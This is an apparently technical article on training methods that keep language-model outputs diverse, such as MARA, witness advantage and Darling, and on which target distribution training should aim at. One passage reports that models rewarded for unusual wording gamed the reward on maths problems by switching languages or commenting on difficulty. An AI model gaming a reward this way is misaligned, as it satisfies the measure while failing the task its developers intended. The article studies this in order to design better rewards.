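Suppose that A and B both have a reward of 1, the reference model's probabilities for A and B are in the ratio 95 to 5, and β is 0.1. B's reward then rises by 0.1 × ln(95/5), or about 0.29. This increase exactly cancels the reference model's bias toward A in the formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty, so the target becomes 50/50.

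In the task where Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2, all but one of the runs with ordinary training ended up giving only one number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and kept the correct format.

The gains were less clear in ordinary conversation. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with RLOO, an established RL method, and with two versions of MARA built on it. The score from a separate reward model was 1.28 with RLOO, 1.45 with MARA using a reverse-KL penalty, and 1.60 with MARA using a forward-KL penalty. The average number of distinct replies rose from 3.9 with RLOO to 4.1 and 4.6 respectively, though the increase to 4.1 was within the margin of error. Another measure of variety in meaning barely changed and stayed below the base model's.

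MARA and inverse probability scaling also increased the number of distinct, high-scoring molecules that a chemical model found. On one task, MARA raised the number from 6,569 to 6,834, and inverse probability scaling raised it from 5,695 to 7,371. These gains aren't directly comparable, since on a second task the same baseline method, REINVENT, found 5,433 molecules in one paper and only one molecule in the other.

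A KL penalty normally discourages strange replies that a faulty grader scores highly. MARA's formula cancels that protection for every reply above the threshold, so the grader's mistakes can do more harm.

### Training towards stated odds

When the goal is a specific distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, no single reply is right or wrong. Scoring a whole group of replies by how closely its proportions match the target gives GRPO no training signal, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. If nine of ten replies are A and one is B, the total variation distance from the target is 0.2, so every reply gets a reward of −0.2. The average is also −0.2, so every advantage is zero.

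Arabi and colleagues solve this problem with the witness advantage, which gives each reply the reward

2(q − p̂),

where q is the target probability of the reply's answer and p̂ is the share of the other replies that give the same answer. In the example, eight of the other nine replies match each A, so each A earns 2 × (0.7 − 0.89) ≈ −0.38. No other reply matches the B, which earns 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. After GRPO subtracts the average, each A has an advantage of about −0.10 and the B has 0.88. Training therefore makes B more common.

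Leaving the scored reply out of p̂ protects rare answers. Suppose an answer should appear 1% of the time and appears once in a group of 64. If p̂ included that reply, the answer's estimated share would be 1.6%, and the rule would penalize the answer even though the model might be producing it too rarely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 distributions in about an hour on one GPU. The table shows median results for 100 distributions from families not in the training set, along with scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval).

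| Method | Excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.59 | 58% | 51% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.52 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.48 | 58% | 51% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.41 | 48% | 28% |
| Witness advantage | 0.38 | 58% | 53% |

Supervised training reduced the error by nearly as much but badly damaged the model's other abilities. Using the witness advantage avoided that damage, though the model was still far from a good sampler on unfamiliar distributions.

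Results were much better on tasks with at most six options. After training on survey answers and on draws from an urn of coloured balls, the model's error on new examples of these tasks fell by 80% to 92%. When the prompt left out the probabilities, so that the model had to infer them from the balls or the respondents' country, the error still fell by 56% to 69%. This training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

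### Rewarding replies for being different

Most requests for stories or advice have no target distribution or list of valid answers. Li and colleagues, whose Llama model kept recommending Amazon for leather wallets, developed a method called Darling for such cases. A classifier groups replies to a prompt that mean the same thing. Each reply's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its quality score is multiplied by two-thirds, and a unique joke's by one.

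The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They measured variety as the number of distinct answers to a prompt, and quality as how often a judge model preferred the replies to those of a reference model.

| Version | Distinct answers | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.3 | 32% |
| GRPO | 2.1 | 49% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 2.3 | 53% |
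| Darling | 5.5 | 55% |

Darling leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The third row shows that this change alone accounts for more than half of Darling's quality gain over GRPO, but hardly any of its gain in variety. Darling did slightly worse than GRPO on one set of hard prompts, with a win rate of 31% compared with GRPO's 34%.

On competition maths, Darling did better than GRPO on both single and repeated attempts. For Qwen3-14B, average pass@1 was 1.9 percentage points higher and pass@128 was 10.2 points higher.

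The way variety is measured affects what models learn to do. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording instead of different meanings, models often earned the reward on maths problems by switching languages or commenting on how difficult the problem was. Darling itself may have a milder side effect. On the wallet question, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained with it suggested Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice), but added long explanations when the user had asked for just one suggestion.

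### Choosing a subject before writing

Springer and colleagues separate what a reply is about from how well the model writes it. During pretraining, they add short tags before each passage that describe details such as its topic, location and characters. During SFT, the model sees similar tags before each example reply but isn't trained to predict them. The finished model first writes its own tags, then a reply that fits them. This is meant to teach the model the style and helpfulness of the SFT examples without their narrow range of subjects.

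In one sample, the model wrote tags for Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein, then began a story about a young woman named Amira that also features Mir Hussein. A model trained with standard SFT wrote about a young girl named Alice.

In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, standard SFT lowered the story diversity score from 8.56 to 6.88. SFT with tags lowered it only to 8.30, avoiding about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without.

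The main drawback is that the developer has to include the tags in pretraining, since adding them only during SFT gave a much smaller benefit. The experiments also didn't include RL, which could narrow the choice of tags if it rewarded some subjects more than others.

### Which distribution should training aim at?

When every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one earns 0, inverse probability scaling and MARA both aim to give the correct answers equal probability. When rewards vary, their targets can be very different. Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and 100 poor answers, each with a reward of 0.1. The table shows the probabilities each method would ideally produce.

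| Method | A | B | All poor answers together | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL without a KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 8% | 8% | 84% | 0.24 |
| MARA with a threshold of 0.9 and a very weak KL penalty | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Darling without a KL penalty | 53% | 47% | 0% | 0.95 |

Inverse probability scaling gives each poor answer only a tenth of A's share, but there are 100 poor answers, so together they get ten times A's share. In the light game, guessing green earns 0.7 on average and guessing red earns 0.3, so a player following the same rule would guess green 70% of the time, as a probability matcher does. Sampling in proportion to reward therefore earns less on average than maximizing whenever worse answers still receive some reward.

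A developer can avoid this by giving unacceptable answers a reward of zero. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward in the example would change the target to 53% A and 47% B. This change would not affect ordinary RL, which depends only on the differences between rewards.

MARA depends just as heavily on its threshold. If the threshold were 0.1, all 102 answers would count as good and get equal probability, and the average reward would fall to 0.12.

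With Darling, the model settles at the point where A and B receive equal reward after the adjustment for variety, just as foragers spread out until they all get the same amount of food. A poor answer can receive a reward of at most 0.1, even if no other reply resembles it, so the model stops producing it.

### Matching the remedy to the use

Giving good answers equal shares is useful when someone can check the results, as in a search for new molecules. But random variety isn't always the best way to search. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, A with a 70% chance and B with a 30% chance, and a user can check two answers. If a model gives each answer half the time, two samples include the right one 75% of the time, because half the time the samples are the same. One reply that lists both answers always includes it. Training for variety is more useful when attempts are too long to list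 together, as with long proofs, or when many copies of the model run in parallel without access to each other's results.

Rewards can also represent something people have to share. If a grader scored each food stall location by its customers' total spending, $6,000 in the square and $4,000 at the station, inverse probability scaling would recommend the square 60% of the time and the station 40%. Stall owners who followed these recommendations would approximate the ideal free distribution, so sampling in proportion to reward would be the right policy here.

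Simulated survey respondents need the proportions found in a real population, and a player facing an exploitative opponent needs the equilibrium mix. Hedging against a shared risk also requires specific proportions, which depend on how often each outcome occurs and what each choice then yields. Scores for individual replies don't supply these proportions, so someone has to state or calculate them. If the options fit in a short list, a program with a random-number generator can then choose among them in those proportions without retraining the model. The witness advantage is more useful when the model has to infer the odds from context or when no such program is available.

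None of these training methods makes a model explore as Thompson sampling does, because the right proportions change with each result. The doctor who gives treatment B to 27% of her patients should use it less after each failure, but a model trained to choose B 27% of the time would keep choosing it at that rate unless something recalculated the target.
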